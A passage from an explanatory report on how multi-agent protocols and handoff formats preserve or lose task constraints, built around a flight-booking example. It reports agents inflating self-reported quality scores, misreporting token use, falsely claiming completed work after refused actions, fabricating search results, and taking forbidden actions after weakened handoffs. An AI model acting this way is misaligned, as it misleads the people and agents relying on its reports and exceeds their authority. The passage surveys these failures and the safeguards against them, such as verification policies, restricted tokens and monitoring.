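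In the comparison, the MCP version took 1,255 lines of code against 1,898 for A2A, four kinds of coordination mechanism against ten, and two steps for each delegation against six. A2A met six of the study's seven requirements and MCP met five, because only A2A natively supported conversations over several turns, with task states and a way to wait for input. MCP developers had to build this themselves. The study appeared in July 2026 but does not take MCP's tasks into account, so this conclusion is already partly out of date. The study presents its results as observations from one narrow design, and it did not measure how well either protocol preserved the user's requirements.

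A2A version 1.0 added an operation for listing tasks, which helps clients recover lost work. MCP removed its listing operation from the July 2026 version because, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the protocol no longer kept sessions that could show which tasks a client was allowed to see. An MCP client that loses a task's identifier can't ask for a list, so it needs to store the identifier together with the call that created the task.

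An MCP task also counts as "completed" if a tool runs but returns an error as its result. The "failed" status applies only to errors in the protocol's own request handling, so the client agent has to inspect the result to find out whether the travel company booked anything.

### Delegation contracts in LDP

The LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP) comes closest to giving the objective a structure of its own. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, adds a delegation contract to it, which a client agent can attach to a task. Prakash's example asks for a summary of a quarterly report in at most 300 words. The Helsinki booking would fit the same fields:

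```json
{
  "contract_id": "ctr-81",
  "objective": "Book four people from Berlin to Helsinki",
  "success_criteria": [
    "arrival by 18:00 Helsinki time on 11 March",
    "refundable fares",
    "tickets cost at most €2,400 in total"
  ],
  "policy": {
    "failure_policy": "fail_closed",
    "budget": {"max_tokens": 60000, "max_cost_usd": 2.00},
    "safety_constraints": ["do not pay until finance has approved"],
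    "max_delegation_depth": 1
  },
  "deadline": "2027-03-05T17:00:00Z"
}
```

Unlike A2A's core, the contract separates the goal from the tests of success and from the limits on the agent's conduct. But most of these fields contain ordinary sentences, and the software checks only two of the fields.

| Field | Kind of value | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| `objective` | Text | Nobody automatically; the remote agent interprets it |
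| `success_criteria` | List of texts | Nobody automatically |
| `budget` | Numbers | The client agent's software, when the result arrives |
| `safety_constraints` | List of texts | Nobody automatically |
| `max_delegation_depth` | Number | Nobody; LDP records the limit without enforcing it |
| `deadline` | Date and time | The client agent's software, when the result arrives |

The two checked fields also limit the wrong things for a travel booking. In Prakash's example, `budget` limits the tokens (the units of text a model processes) and money the agent uses for its own work, and `deadline` is when the client agent needs the result. These limits are useful, but they don't cover ticket prices or the plane's arrival time, so a travel agent could spend €9,600 on fares and still pass both automatic checks.

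The failure policy determines what happens after a violation. Prakash describes a summarising agent that uses 8,200 tokens under a limit of 6,000. With `fail_closed`, the client's software rejects the result and reports a typed error with the code `CONTRACT_VIOLATED` and the category "policy". It keeps the agent's output as a partial result, so the client agent can inspect it, accept it anyway or send the task to a cheaper agent. With `fail_open`, the software accepts the result and logs the violation.

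Typed errors are useful because a program can react to them without interpreting a sentence. LDP marks a lost connection as worth retrying and a contract violation as something to escalate. Without this distinction, a client agent might retry after every failure and pay for the same oversized summary several times.

Checking on receipt works for a summary, which the client agent can discard, but it works badly for a purchase, because the travel agent may have paid for a booking by the time the client's software rejects it. "Closed" describes only what the client does with the report. Prakash states that contracts express intent and support auditing but do not restrain a hostile agent. An agent can misreport how many tokens it used, and one that does not understand contracts processes the task as if there were none. The client agent therefore needs to confirm beforehand that the remote agent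 reads contracts.

Prakash's experiments mainly test a different addition to LDP, a label that shows whether a quality score comes from the agent itself or from an outside check. In a simulation with ten agents, three overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing agents at random for 100 tasks gave an average quality of 0.68. Choosing the highest self-reported score gave only 0.55, because one of the three exaggerating agents always had the highest score. Choosing by true quality gave 0.95, a best case because the simulation supplied the true scores instead of having an evaluator estimate them.

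The effect depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Choosing agents by their self-reported scores did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 variations. In a small test with real Claude models, random choice scored 9.30 out of 10 over ten tasks, and choosing by self-reported scores scored 8.90. Choosing by verified quality also scored 9.30, but it always selected the same model that judged the answers. The results are a good reason to distrust what agents advertise about themselves, but they provide no evidence about contracts.

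For the contracts themselves, Prakash measured only overhead. Adding one increased a task message from 972 to 1,497 bytes, and checking the budget and deadline took less than a millionth of a second. Both are trivial next to a call to a language model. Prakash did not compare an agent that receives a contract with one that receives the same requirements in a paragraph, so the benefit of the structure is unknown.

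### Proposed additions to A2A

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues criticise A2A for being designed for coordination and not for safety between parties that may be hostile. They object that a client accepts a task marked "completed" without further verification, and that A2A has no standard place to attach a proof. A2A also lacks a structured way to negotiate scope, cost and liability before work starts, and they consider free text too brittle for this. They suggest several new fields and message types as illustrations but did not build or test them.

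The most relevant proposal is a `verification_policy` in the A2A task object. It lists the evidence the remote agent must supply. For each item, it can require a signature and name a validator, a separate service that checks the evidence. In the proposal's example, a programming agent must supply a log of software tests and a cryptographic proof that a particular computation ran correctly. Another setting links verification to money held in escrow. An agent that can't produce the evidence should decline the task before starting.

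For the Helsinki booking, the policy could require the airline's own record of the four tickets and name a service that retrieves it. The fare rules in that record would then determine whether the tickets meet the criterion "refundable". The cryptographic proof would add little, since it can show that a program ran correctly but not that an airline has reserved a seat. The policy also covers only the evidence for success, not the goal or the priorities.

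Tomašev and colleagues put the field in the task object, which an A2A client agent can't write to. The client would have to send the policy in its first message, and the remote agent's server would have to copy it into the task. The field would be much more valuable if a rule required the server to copy the policy unchanged. The client could then compare the copy with its original and cancel the task if they differed.

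Before choosing an agent, a client could broadcast a request for quotes, which the proposal calls a `Task_RFQ`. Interested agents would answer with signed bids containing an estimated cost and duration, a privacy guarantee, a deposit that backs their reputation and an expiry time. This resembles Contract Net, with signatures and deposits added for a market where agents don't know each other, and it would likewise let the client agent apply its price limit to the bids. But the example bid includes only the agent's own charge and nothing about the quality of the result, so a travel market would need more fields for the fare, arrival time and refund rules.

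Monitoring could have typed levels too. For MCP, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a stream of progress information with four settings: whether the agent is running, updates to its high-level plan, a trace of its reasoning, and its full internal state. The second setting would suit the booking well, because a plan that read "find the cheapest seats, then pay" would show the client agent that the refund rule and the approval were missing while it could still intervene. The higher settings would reveal more, but a company that chose A2A because it keeps an agent's workings private would probably refuse them.

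The proposal limits authority with delegation capability tokens, which are access credentials with restrictions attached, such as permission to read only one folder. MCP by itself gives a caller full use of a tool or none, according to Tomašev and colleagues. With a restricted token, the travel agent could search fares and hold seats, but the booking system would refuse a payment. This limit is much stronger than a sentence in a contract because it works even if the travel agent fails to apply the rule. However, it works only if the booking system recognises the restriction and the travel agent has no other way to pay.

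### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to money. Tomašev and colleagues described its mandates in early 2026 as cryptographically signed statements that authorise an agent to spend funds or incur costs on somebody's behalf. A mandate caps the financial loss from a failed task, and the signature leaves a record of who authorised what, which the signer can't later deny.

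A €2,400 mandate would protect the Helsinki booking even if the travel agent misread the cap as a price per person, because any payment above the total should fail. The mandate could also enforce the finance approval if only the finance department could sign it. The travel agent could not pay without that signature, and would not need to understand the company's approval rules.

But a payment within the limit can still be for the wrong tickets. If the travel agent bought non-refundable tickets for €2,000, the mandate would have limited the loss but not prevented it. Tomašev and colleagues note that AP2 cannot verify how well an agent has done the task. It also has no escrow, no staged payments and no way to recover money within the protocol, so connecting payment to the state of a task requires custom software or an outside contract system.

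The Universal Commerce Protocol gives agents and sellers a shared language for finding products, checking out and arranging delivery, and it requires cryptographic proof that the buyer authorised the payment. Tomašev and colleagues think it would need to be extended significantly to handle work that isn't a commercial transaction.

### The designs compared

The table sets the designs against the parts of an objective. "Text" means that a field exists but holds ordinary language.

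| Design | Goal | Constraints | Success criteria | Priorities and purpose | Limits of authority | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract Net | Short description in a simple formal language | No slot in the announcement; the manager can apply them to bids | No slot; a custom procedure can test the result | No slot | Eligibility to bid | Bidders check their own eligibility; the manager ranks bids |
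| FIPA-ACL | Inside the content, with a named vocabulary | Inside the content | Inside the content | Inside the content | Inside the content | The receiver, which may reply "not understood" |
| MCP tool call with a task | Tool name and arguments | Arguments that the tool's author has provided | A schema can fix the form of the result | Only if the tool has arguments for them | Separate tools for separate steps, if available | Software checks types; the client agent judges the result |
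| LDP delegation contract | Text | Typed for the agent's own costs and delivery date; otherwise text | Text | No field | Typed delegation depth, not enforced; otherwise text | The client agent's software checks costs and delivery date afterwards |
| Proposed A2A additions | No new field | Restrictions on access | Required evidence, with a named validator | No field; the client agent can compare bids | Restricted access tokens | The validator, and the system that the token opens |
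| AP2 mandate | Authorisation to spend | Spending ceiling | No check on the quality of the work | None described | Signed permission to pay | The payment system |

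## Whether typed fields preserve constraints better than free text

Agents follow a constraint more often when it is worded as an explicit ban or order, and most reliably when software blocks the forbidden action. Putting the same information into labelled fields, with nothing else changed, has made only small and inconsistent differences in experiments so far. None of these experiments tested A2A itself, and nearly all used synthetic tasks.

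Suppose the client agent replaces its paragraph about the Helsinki trip with typed fields, and the travel agent then makes fewer mistakes. There are three possible explanations:

- The fields add information. A sentence can give "18:00" without a time zone, while a time field can require one. An empty field for approvals may also remind the client agent to mention finance.
- The fields organise information that was already there. The €2,400 limit gets a name and a line of its own, which may make it easier for a language model to find and repeat.
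- Software enforces the fields. A payment system compares the fare with the number 2,400 and refuses a higher charge.

A client agent can get the benefits of added information and better organisation from free text, by writing the time zone into a sentence and putting headings over its paragraphs. To show that typed fields are better in themselves, an experiment has to give the typed and free-text versions the same information and enforce neither, and few experiments do this.

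### How a requirement stops binding

A handoff can mention a requirement without keeping it binding. Sun and colleagues measured how often this happens in 1,296 episodes with six language-model configurations. In each episode, a reviewer agent read the full record of a workplace request, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log, and identified an unmet requirement that blocked it. A separate model call wrote the handoff, and an executor agent that saw the handoff but not the full policy then chose an action from a fixed list. Any loss of the requirement must therefore have happened after the review.

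Sun and colleagues compared several ways of writing the handoff. They counted a blocker as weakened if the handoff lost a necessary element, such as the ban or the permitted alternative, or turned the ban into a caveat or something to check later.

| What the model did with the blocker | Blockers weakened | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it over several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
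| Compressed it but kept the schema | 27.8% | 0% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for a later agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

The two compression results are the study's best evidence for structure. Multistep compression lost the ban in 86.1% of handoffs and the responsible party in 88.9%. When the model kept the schema, these loss rates fell to 9.7% and 22.2%.

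However, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their compression procedures vary the number of steps, the framing and the schema together, so the schema may not explain the whole difference. They also simulated the entire chain of steps in a single model response. The damaged handoffs already had status fields next to their text, so fields alone were not enough to keep a requirement binding.

Leaving the approval to a later agent weakened fewer blockers than multistep compression but led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. An executor may continue because a note such as "finance can confirm at the payment stage" reads like a plan for handling the approval. The note doesn't specify who must confirm or what happens if nobody does.

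The executor's instructions also affect these rates. Sun and colleagues told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative, to stop for an explicit blocker or a duty to check approval, and not to stop for a caveat. Turning a ban into a caveat therefore removed the executor's reason to stop. In a separate test on 64 badly damaged handoffs, adding an instruction to check for visible authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. A real travel agent could be more or less cautious than the executor in the experiment.

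The models differed widely too. Across all conditions, 64.8% of episodes with DeepSeek V4 Pro in reasoning mode had a weakened blocker, compared with 22.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. In a smaller validation run, the rate for GPT-5.4 without reasoning was 2.9%.

### Explicit wording

Sun and colleagues also repaired damaged handoffs by adding one element at a time, in 64 episodes for each repair.

| Element added | Forbidden actions | Blockers still weakened |
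|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 95.3% |
| The ban itself | 0% | 73.4% |
| The missing requirement | 73.4% | 89.1% |
| The responsible party | 21.9% | 81.2% |
| The permitted alternative | 10.9% | 89.1% |
| All four | 0% | 0% |

For the booking, this suggests that "do not pay" would work by itself, while "finance has not approved yet" would have little effect. The ban alone would still leave the handoff incomplete, because the agent wouldn't know whose approval to wait for. Explicit bans also worked in the experiment partly because the executor had instructions to stop for explicit blockers.

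When Sun and colleagues added all four elements to the 64 badly damaged handoffs, the share of runs in which the executor recognised the blocker rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and the share ending in a forbidden action fell from 85.2% to zero. When they left out only the ban, recognition rose to just 40.6%, and 7.0% of runs still ended in a forbidden action. Recognition stayed above 90%, with no forbidden actions, when they left out any other single element.

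These repairs restored information that the handoffs had lost, so they show that complete information helps. They don't show whether fields work better than sentences, because each repair both inserted a statement and updated the matching status field, and the executor could have responded to either.

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the wording of restrictions in free text. Agents received a private fact, such as an appointment with an immigration lawyer, along with information needed for a task. They then wrote a message for an audience that should not learn the fact. Only the wording of the restriction changed. The table shows how many of 48 messages revealed the fact.

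| Restriction in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| A vague hint to use discretion | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| A polite suggestion not to disclose it | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| A statement that it is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| An order not to disclose it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These counts come from searching for the fact and its known aliases. A language-model judge that also looked for paraphrases found more leaks in most conditions, but it found the same steep drop between the vague hint and the polite suggestion.

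Wording made a very large difference even without a typed field. Free text can therefore express the constraint well if it says "Do not pay until finance has approved" rather than "please keep finance in the loop". A typed field may still help a careless writer, because a value such as `approvalRequired: true` can't be worded as a vague hint.

### The same information in a different layout

Wang and colleagues also made the most direct comparison of handoff formats. Each model summarised 36 short conversations in five formats, and a language-model judge scored how well the summaries preserved the restrictions, from 0 (all lost) to 1 (all fully preserved).

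| Format | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.976 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
| Shortened free text | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Instruction to preserve restrictions | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Template with sections | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.941 |
| Schema with typed fields | 0.938 | 0.834 | 0.847 |

The typed schema did worse than free text with two of the models and better with DeepSeek. A template with sections did better than the schema with all three models, and so did an instruction to preserve the restrictions. The schema produced the longest handoffs, 4 to 8.5 times the length of the original conversation, so it did not lose restrictions for lack of space.

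Each score comes from only 36 handoffs, so some of these differences are small enough to be chance. The conversations averaged 29 words, and fields might help more when an agent has to find a restriction in a long document. But the study gives no reason to expect a schema to preserve restrictions simply because it has a field for them.

The length limit mattered more than the choice of format. When Wang and colleagues allowed only 25 words, the scores for restrictions fell to 0.690, 0.580 and 0.557, while scores for ordinary facts stayed above 0.97. A summary of the Helsinki request would probably keep the cities and date but might drop the finance approval. Changing a restriction's label from "context" to "instructions" moved the scores by no more than about 0.07 in either direction, so the label did not reliably make the models keep the restriction.

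*Signed but Not Safe* compares handoff formats by the agents' final decisions. In its synthetic office tasks, one agent reads a request with two mandatory requirements and writes a handoff. Two other agents propose values for different settings, and a fourth combines the proposals. Code checks the resulting decision against the original requirements. Without an attacker, the small model Qwen3-8B broke a requirement in 30 of 48 tasks after a free-text handoff and in 27 of 48 after a JSON handoff.

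The gap grew when another agent shortened the handoff to at most 120 words before delivery. Free text then led to 36 violations, while JSON stayed at 27. Structure may protect requirements from later summarising, although this result comes from one small model. The study did not run the free-text version of this comparison on its two stronger models.

Results are similar for longer instructions. In *Contractual Skills*, Liu (2026) tested skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Liu organised three skills in the style of GovernSpec, Liu's earlier format for writing task rules as a contract, under headings such as permissions, human approval, evidence and output. A comparison version contained similar information in an ordinary document without the contract fields.

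Language-model judges scored the work of eight models. The models scored between 0.117 and 0.439 points higher with the contract version of the skill than with no skill, on a scale where most scores were already above 4.5. The contract version's advantage over the plain version ranged from −0.008 to 0.081 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the information, and very little from the contract fields. These fields were headings over ordinary text, so the comparison tests the effect of organising the text, not of typing the values.

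In a test with simulated tools, Liu counted how often the eight models attempted high-risk actions such as changing an external record. They made 42 attempts without a skill, 8 with the plain version, 6 with the contract and 4 with a much shorter skill. The counts are too low to rank the three skills, but they don't suggest that more structure makes an agent safer. Claude Opus 4.7 made more attempts with the contract (4) than with no skill (2).

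In Liu's most favourable result, rewriting eight public skills as contracts cut the rate of critical errors from 8.3% to 1.3%. But the rewrites may have added rules that the originals lacked, and Liu did not test a plain-text version with the same additions.

In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) controlled more strictly for differences in information. They generated each tool's prose description and JSON schema from the same definition, then gave one or the other to an agent that had to diagnose software faults. On average, the schema reduced invalid calls from 5.39 to 3.72 but increased unhelpful valid calls from 0.93 to 3.03.

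Part of this rise is probably mechanical, because a call has to be valid before it can count as valid but unhelpful. The two kinds of error combined rose only slightly, from 6.32 to 6.75. The agent completed none of the tasks in either version, and the pilot used a single model with half a billion parameters, far smaller than those in most working agents. Even so, it illustrates a limit of schemas. If the travel agent misreads the budget as a price per person and searches with `maxTotalEur: 9600`, the schema accepts the value because it is a valid number.

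### Well-formed fields with the wrong contents

A wrong value in a field can do as much damage as a missing one. Wang and colleagues gave agents a typed list of the audiences allowed to see each fact. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B leaked nothing in 48 messages each, and Qwen3-32B leaked 4 times. When the researchers reversed the permissions but kept the format, the three models leaked 44, 38 and 35 times respectively, about as often as with no restriction.

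Leaks rose roughly in proportion to the share of audience labels that were wrong. With 5% wrong, the two main models leaked 2 and 3 times, and with 30% wrong, they leaked 11 and 15 times. Wang and colleagues took the correct lists from human annotations, so the experiment doesn't test the difficult step of extracting permissions from a conversation.

They conclude that restrictions should travel in typed fields. Their own results make this less clear, because the other experiment had only one or two leaks when a written order said not to disclose the fact. The two experiments are not a matched comparison, but they suggest that clear free text provides most of the benefit when the agent only has to read the restriction. Typed lists also let software check an audience against the list before sending anything.

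Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that a mismatched contract can be worse than none. They used 1,899 tasks in which a model must follow rules scattered through long documents. In one example, a log must include an exact warning whenever an event number is missing to be valid. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every requirement.

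GPT-5.1 passed 22.55% of the tasks when it answered directly. When it first listed the requirements it had found in the document, it passed 26.09%, and a further step of checking and repair raised this to 28.14%. Compared with answering directly, using a generic list raised the pass rate slightly to 23.80%, while using a list from a different task lowered it to 19.80%.

The lists contained only information from the documents, so the improvement came from finding the relevant rules and stating them together before starting. This is evidence that organising information helps, but the lists were not a typed format, and the same model wrote and used them. The mismatched list points to a risk in reusing templates. A client agent that copied last year's Helsinki request could send a complete, valid set of fields that still contained last year's budget.

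GPT-5.1 had listed 83% of the requirements it still failed after checking and repair. Better fields would not have prevented these failures, because the model already had the requirements in explicit form.

### What enforcement adds

*Signed but Not Safe* also tests having code check the final decision. The agent that reads the request writes each requirement as an exact quotation and a logical rule. For the booking, one rule could be that the total is no higher than 2,400, and another that payment requires approval. Code compares the decision with these rules and gives the agents one chance to correct a violation. If they fail, the system makes no decision.

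The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B in 48 tasks without an attacker.

| Handoff and check | Correct decision | Decision that breaks a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, no check | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| JSON, no check | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| JSON, checked by a language model | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Rules written by the agent, checked by code | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
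| Correct rules supplied in advance, checked by code | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

Adding a check prevented far more violations than changing from free text to JSON. But the check worked mainly by stopping bad decisions, and the share of correct decisions rose by only a few points when the agent had to write the rules itself. Whether this is an improvement depends on the task. For the Helsinki booking, no tickets yet is better than four wrong ones, if somebody finds out in time.

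With two stronger models, the checked rules did slightly worse than unchecked JSON. Violations rose from 2.8% to 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and from 8.3% to 16.7% for gemma-4-12b, with 36 tasks each. These models rarely broke a requirement with unchecked JSON, but they sometimes wrote a rule incorrectly, and the code then enforced the incorrect rule. In 8 of the 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable rules.

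Enforcing constraints can therefore make results worse when converting them into rules is less reliable than letting the agent read the original text. If the client agent turned "at most €2,400 in total" into a limit per passenger, a checker would approve a €9,000 booking that a good travel agent might have questioned.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared showing information to an agent, telling it what to do and enforcing the rules. The agent worked through a purchasing project in 44 turns of conversation. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished steps again without wanting them repeated. An episode counted as a success only if the agent made no mistake. The table shows the success rates for ten-step projects, from 128 episodes each.

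| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| A direct instruction about the requested step | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The instruction, and software that blocks violations | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The checklist was always correct, but it often didn't change what the agent did. In one episode it showed a step as done, and the agent acknowledged this and repeated the step in the same reply. Here again, the information was available to the agent but not binding, even though the record was structured and nobody had compressed or reworded it.

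For the models without reasoning, an explicit instruction worked much better than the checklist, but it required software to work out which step the user meant and whether it was allowed. The client agent's request contains no ongoing advice of this kind. A line such as `approvalStatus: missing` is more like the checklist than like an explicit instruction such as "do not pay now."

Agents that kept their own unverified ledger succeeded in 70% of episodes, compared with 55% for those that read the accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state of a task may constrain an agent more than reading it. The ledger was still less effective than the direct instruction.

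The very high scores for enforcement are partly a result of the design. The software refuses the wrong steps, so even an agent that remembered nothing and attempted every requested step would score at least 99% with it. When replies that cite a step while refusing it were scored differently, the advantage of enforcement over instructions was no longer statistically reliable for Qwen3-235B. Reasoning also narrowed the differences.

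The software also depends on an accurate record of the task. When Zhang and colleagues introduced errors into that record, success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of about 0.8 errors per episode, and to 41% with 1.9. Rewording the user's requests lowered success from 100% to 78% on a smaller set of episodes, because the software sometimes matched a request to the wrong step. The new wording had no measurable effect on agents without enforcement or instructions.

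Results on two outside benchmarks show that enforcement suits some constraints better than others. In a test of airline customer service, software that enforced the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which seldom attempted a forbidden change. In another test, the agent had to recognise from free text when a planned action was due. Qwen3.6-35B scored 63% without help, 55% when the software's judgement was enforced, and 72% when the agent was shown the record without enforcement.

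In the Helsinki booking, software can check whether a payment meets the price cap and has finance approval, just as it can check the airline policy. Deciding whether a connection is "comfortable" requires judgement, and a program that enforced its own answer could reject a good flight.

Enforcement can also leave a failure unreported. Qwen3.6-35B wrote as if the work was complete after 70 of 86 refused actions. An immediate notice of the refusal eliminated these false reports. If a payment system refuses the Helsinki fare, the travel agent needs to receive that refusal before it reports to the client agent, or it may say that the tickets are booked.

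### The cost of a required format

Requiring an agent to answer in a fixed format can stop it from using its tools. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, first noticed this in a working business system. An agent that had search tools and had to answer in a JSON schema returned valid JSON without searching. When the developers switched off only the schema, the agent called its tools.

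Li and colleagues reproduced the problem in several open-weight models. The same models could call tools without the schema and follow the schema without tools. The researchers traced the cause to the software that runs the model, which guarantees valid JSON by blocking every token that would break the format. Some models begin a tool call with `<`, which JSON does not allow at that point, so these models cannot call a tool while the schema is enforced.

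The answers can be misleading. Some models filled the required fields with empty lists, one labelled invented content as simulated search results, and others reported that a search was necessary without running it. A travel agent that invents content in this way could return a made-up flight, price and arrival time that would still pass a schema check.

Li and colleagues restored the tool calls by splitting the work into two passes. The model first uses its tools without a required format, then puts the results into JSON. A client agent can ask for structured results, but it can't see whether an opaque remote agent works this way. The problem depends on the model and the software that runs it, so it doesn't affect every agent that returns JSON.

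Earlier research by Ray, which Li and colleagues cite, used "constraint tax" for a related effect, in which strict formats improve compliance but make answers less accurate. Checking also takes more computation. In *Signed but Not Safe*, a language-model checker increased token use by 52% over unchecked JSON when there was no attacker, and code-checked rules increased it by 22%. Zhong and colleagues' full method needs four model calls for each answer instead of one.

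### Applying the results to A2A

The closest research on lost constraints does not establish whether typed fields or free text preserve them better in A2A. According to the summary in *Signed but Not Safe*, Tianxiao Li and colleagues argue in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) that agents need to maintain constraints as an explicit part of the state of their work. The same review describes a finance study by Li and Wang (2026) in which the loss of policy facts rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% with delegation. Li and Wang proposed structured handoffs as a remedy but did not test them. The evaluation of LDP's delegation contracts measured only their size and speed.

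A2A also differs from the experiments in that it delivers a message without rewriting it. Most of the losses that Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured happened when a model rewrote information for the next agent. In A2A, "refundable fares" and `refundable: true` should both arrive intact. The constraint could still be lost before sending, when the client agent condenses its own instructions into a request, or after delivery, when the travel agent summarises that request for its own use.

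A typed value has an advantage at the later stage if ordinary software copies it. The travel company's program could put `maxTotalEur: 2400` straight into its fare search, with no model in between to drop "in total". In Sun and colleagues' experiment, copying the blocker directly prevented every loss. But if the travel company pastes the fields into a prompt, its model has to read them like any other text.

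One team also controlled every agent in the experiments, so the receiving agent was built to expect the format it got. An unfamiliar A2A agent might ignore a field it doesn't recognise, but its model could still interpret the same constraint written as a sentence.

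## What typed fields leave out of an objective

Even if the Helsinki request reaches the travel agent intact and software enforces every field, the fields contain only what the client agent anticipated and could express as a checkable value. They leave out much of what a person would want a travel agent to know, which matters most when no flight satisfies every constraint.

### Three flights, each breaking one constraint

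In this example, the travel agent finds three ways to get four people to Helsinki.

| Flight | Total price | Arrival | Refundable | Constraint it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over budget | €2,460 | 16:30 on 11 March | Yes | Price, by €60 |
| Late | €2,080 | 09:30 on 12 March | Yes | Arrival time, by 15.5 hours |
| Non-refundable | €2,160 | 16:30 on 11 March | No | Fare type |

A program that checks price, arrival time and fare type rejects all three flights because each violates one constraint. Anyone who knows the purpose of the trip would drop the late flight immediately, because it lands half an hour after the hearing starts, while the other two get everyone there in time.

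Which of these two is better depends on why the company wants refundable fares, not on the hearing. If the reason is that the hearing might be postponed, the choice is partly arithmetic. The over-budget flight costs €300 more than the non-refundable one, but the company gets its €2,460 back if the trip is called off. If the probability of postponement is *p*, the over-budget flight has an expected cost of €2,460 × (1 − *p*), while the non-refundable one costs €2,160 either way. The over-budget flight is cheaper on average if *p* is above about 12%.

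The company's lawyers may have a good idea of *p*, but the travel agent has none. The calculation is also irrelevant if €2,400 is the most that a funder will reimburse. Constraints exist for different reasons, and the number 2,400 doesn't show which reason applies.

The travel agent still has to ask before relaxing a constraint, but knowing about the hearing lets it offer two sensible options instead of reporting that it found nothing.

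### Why a priority field is not enough

The client agent could add a field that ranks the constraints, with arrival time first, refundability second and price last. If the travel agent gives up the lowest-ranked constraint first, it books the over-budget flight, which is probably a good choice. But a ranking contains no amounts, so the travel agent would also pay €9,000 for refundable seats before it considered non-refundable ones at €2,160.

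Numeric weights can express amounts. Suppose a travel agent books the flight with the fewest penalty points, where a flight gets one point for each euro over budget, 10 for each hour past the deadline and 200 if it is non-refundable.

| Flight | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Over budget | 60 × 1 | 60 |
| Late | 15.5 × 10 | 155 |
| Non-refundable | 200 | 200 |

The travel agent still chooses the over-budget flight. But if that flight sells out, the agent books the late one, and all four people miss the start of the hearing.

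Doubling the weight on lateness would fix this case, but the harm from lateness doesn't rise steadily by the hour. Landing at 21:00 on 11 March is a nuisance, while landing at 09:30 the next morning defeats the purpose of the trip. A developer could add a very large penalty for landing after 08:00 on 12 March, but that would express the purpose as a number that would be wrong as soon as the court moved the hearing to the afternoon. An agent that has been told about the hearing can adjust when it receives the new time.

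*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that weights also have a deeper problem. It adopts the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that a feature favouring an action in one case can count against it in another. Arriving early is usually an advantage because it leaves time for delays, but it becomes a drawback if one of the travellers has to sign papers in Berlin that morning. A fixed weight on early arrival can't be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

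A company that books hundreds of similar trips could still estimate weights from its past choices, and they would probably work well for ordinary bookings. They are least reliable in unusual cases, when the travel agent most needs guidance.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists have studied the same difficulty in written agreements. A complete contract would cover everything that could ever happen, but Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, observes that real contracts are poorly worded, ambiguous and missing important things. In Hart's example, the owner of a power plant next to a coal mine needs pure coal for many years, but cannot specify purity in advance because coal has many potential impurities. If ash turns out ten years later to be the impurity that matters, the mine's owner may be entitled to deliver coal with a high ash content.

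*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the theory of incomplete contracts to the objectives that people give AI systems. It concludes that mistakes in reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behaviour during training, are routine and largely unavoidable. Most of its reasons apply equally well to a request from one agent to another.

| Why contracts are incomplete | In the flight booking |
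|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | The request doesn't mention a strike at Helsinki airport |
| Thinking and drafting cost too much | The client agent could write a rule for a lost passport, but it isn't worth the effort |
| Nobody can describe or verify the condition clearly | "A comfortable journey" |
| The parties expect to know more later | The return flight depends on how long the hearing lasts |
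| A third party will settle the matter | Finance decides whether to approve the price |

Adding more fields helps mainly with the first two, and only for circumstances that somebody has thought of.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because they include implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward function leaves out vases. A human worker with an equally short contract walks around the vase, because the worker knows that courts, employers and other people would treat breaking it as wrong.

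A rule against breaking vases would not be enough either. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, but it may be wrong again if the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems need a way to consult the norms around a task, because building in a fixed set of norms would be as impossible as writing a complete contract.

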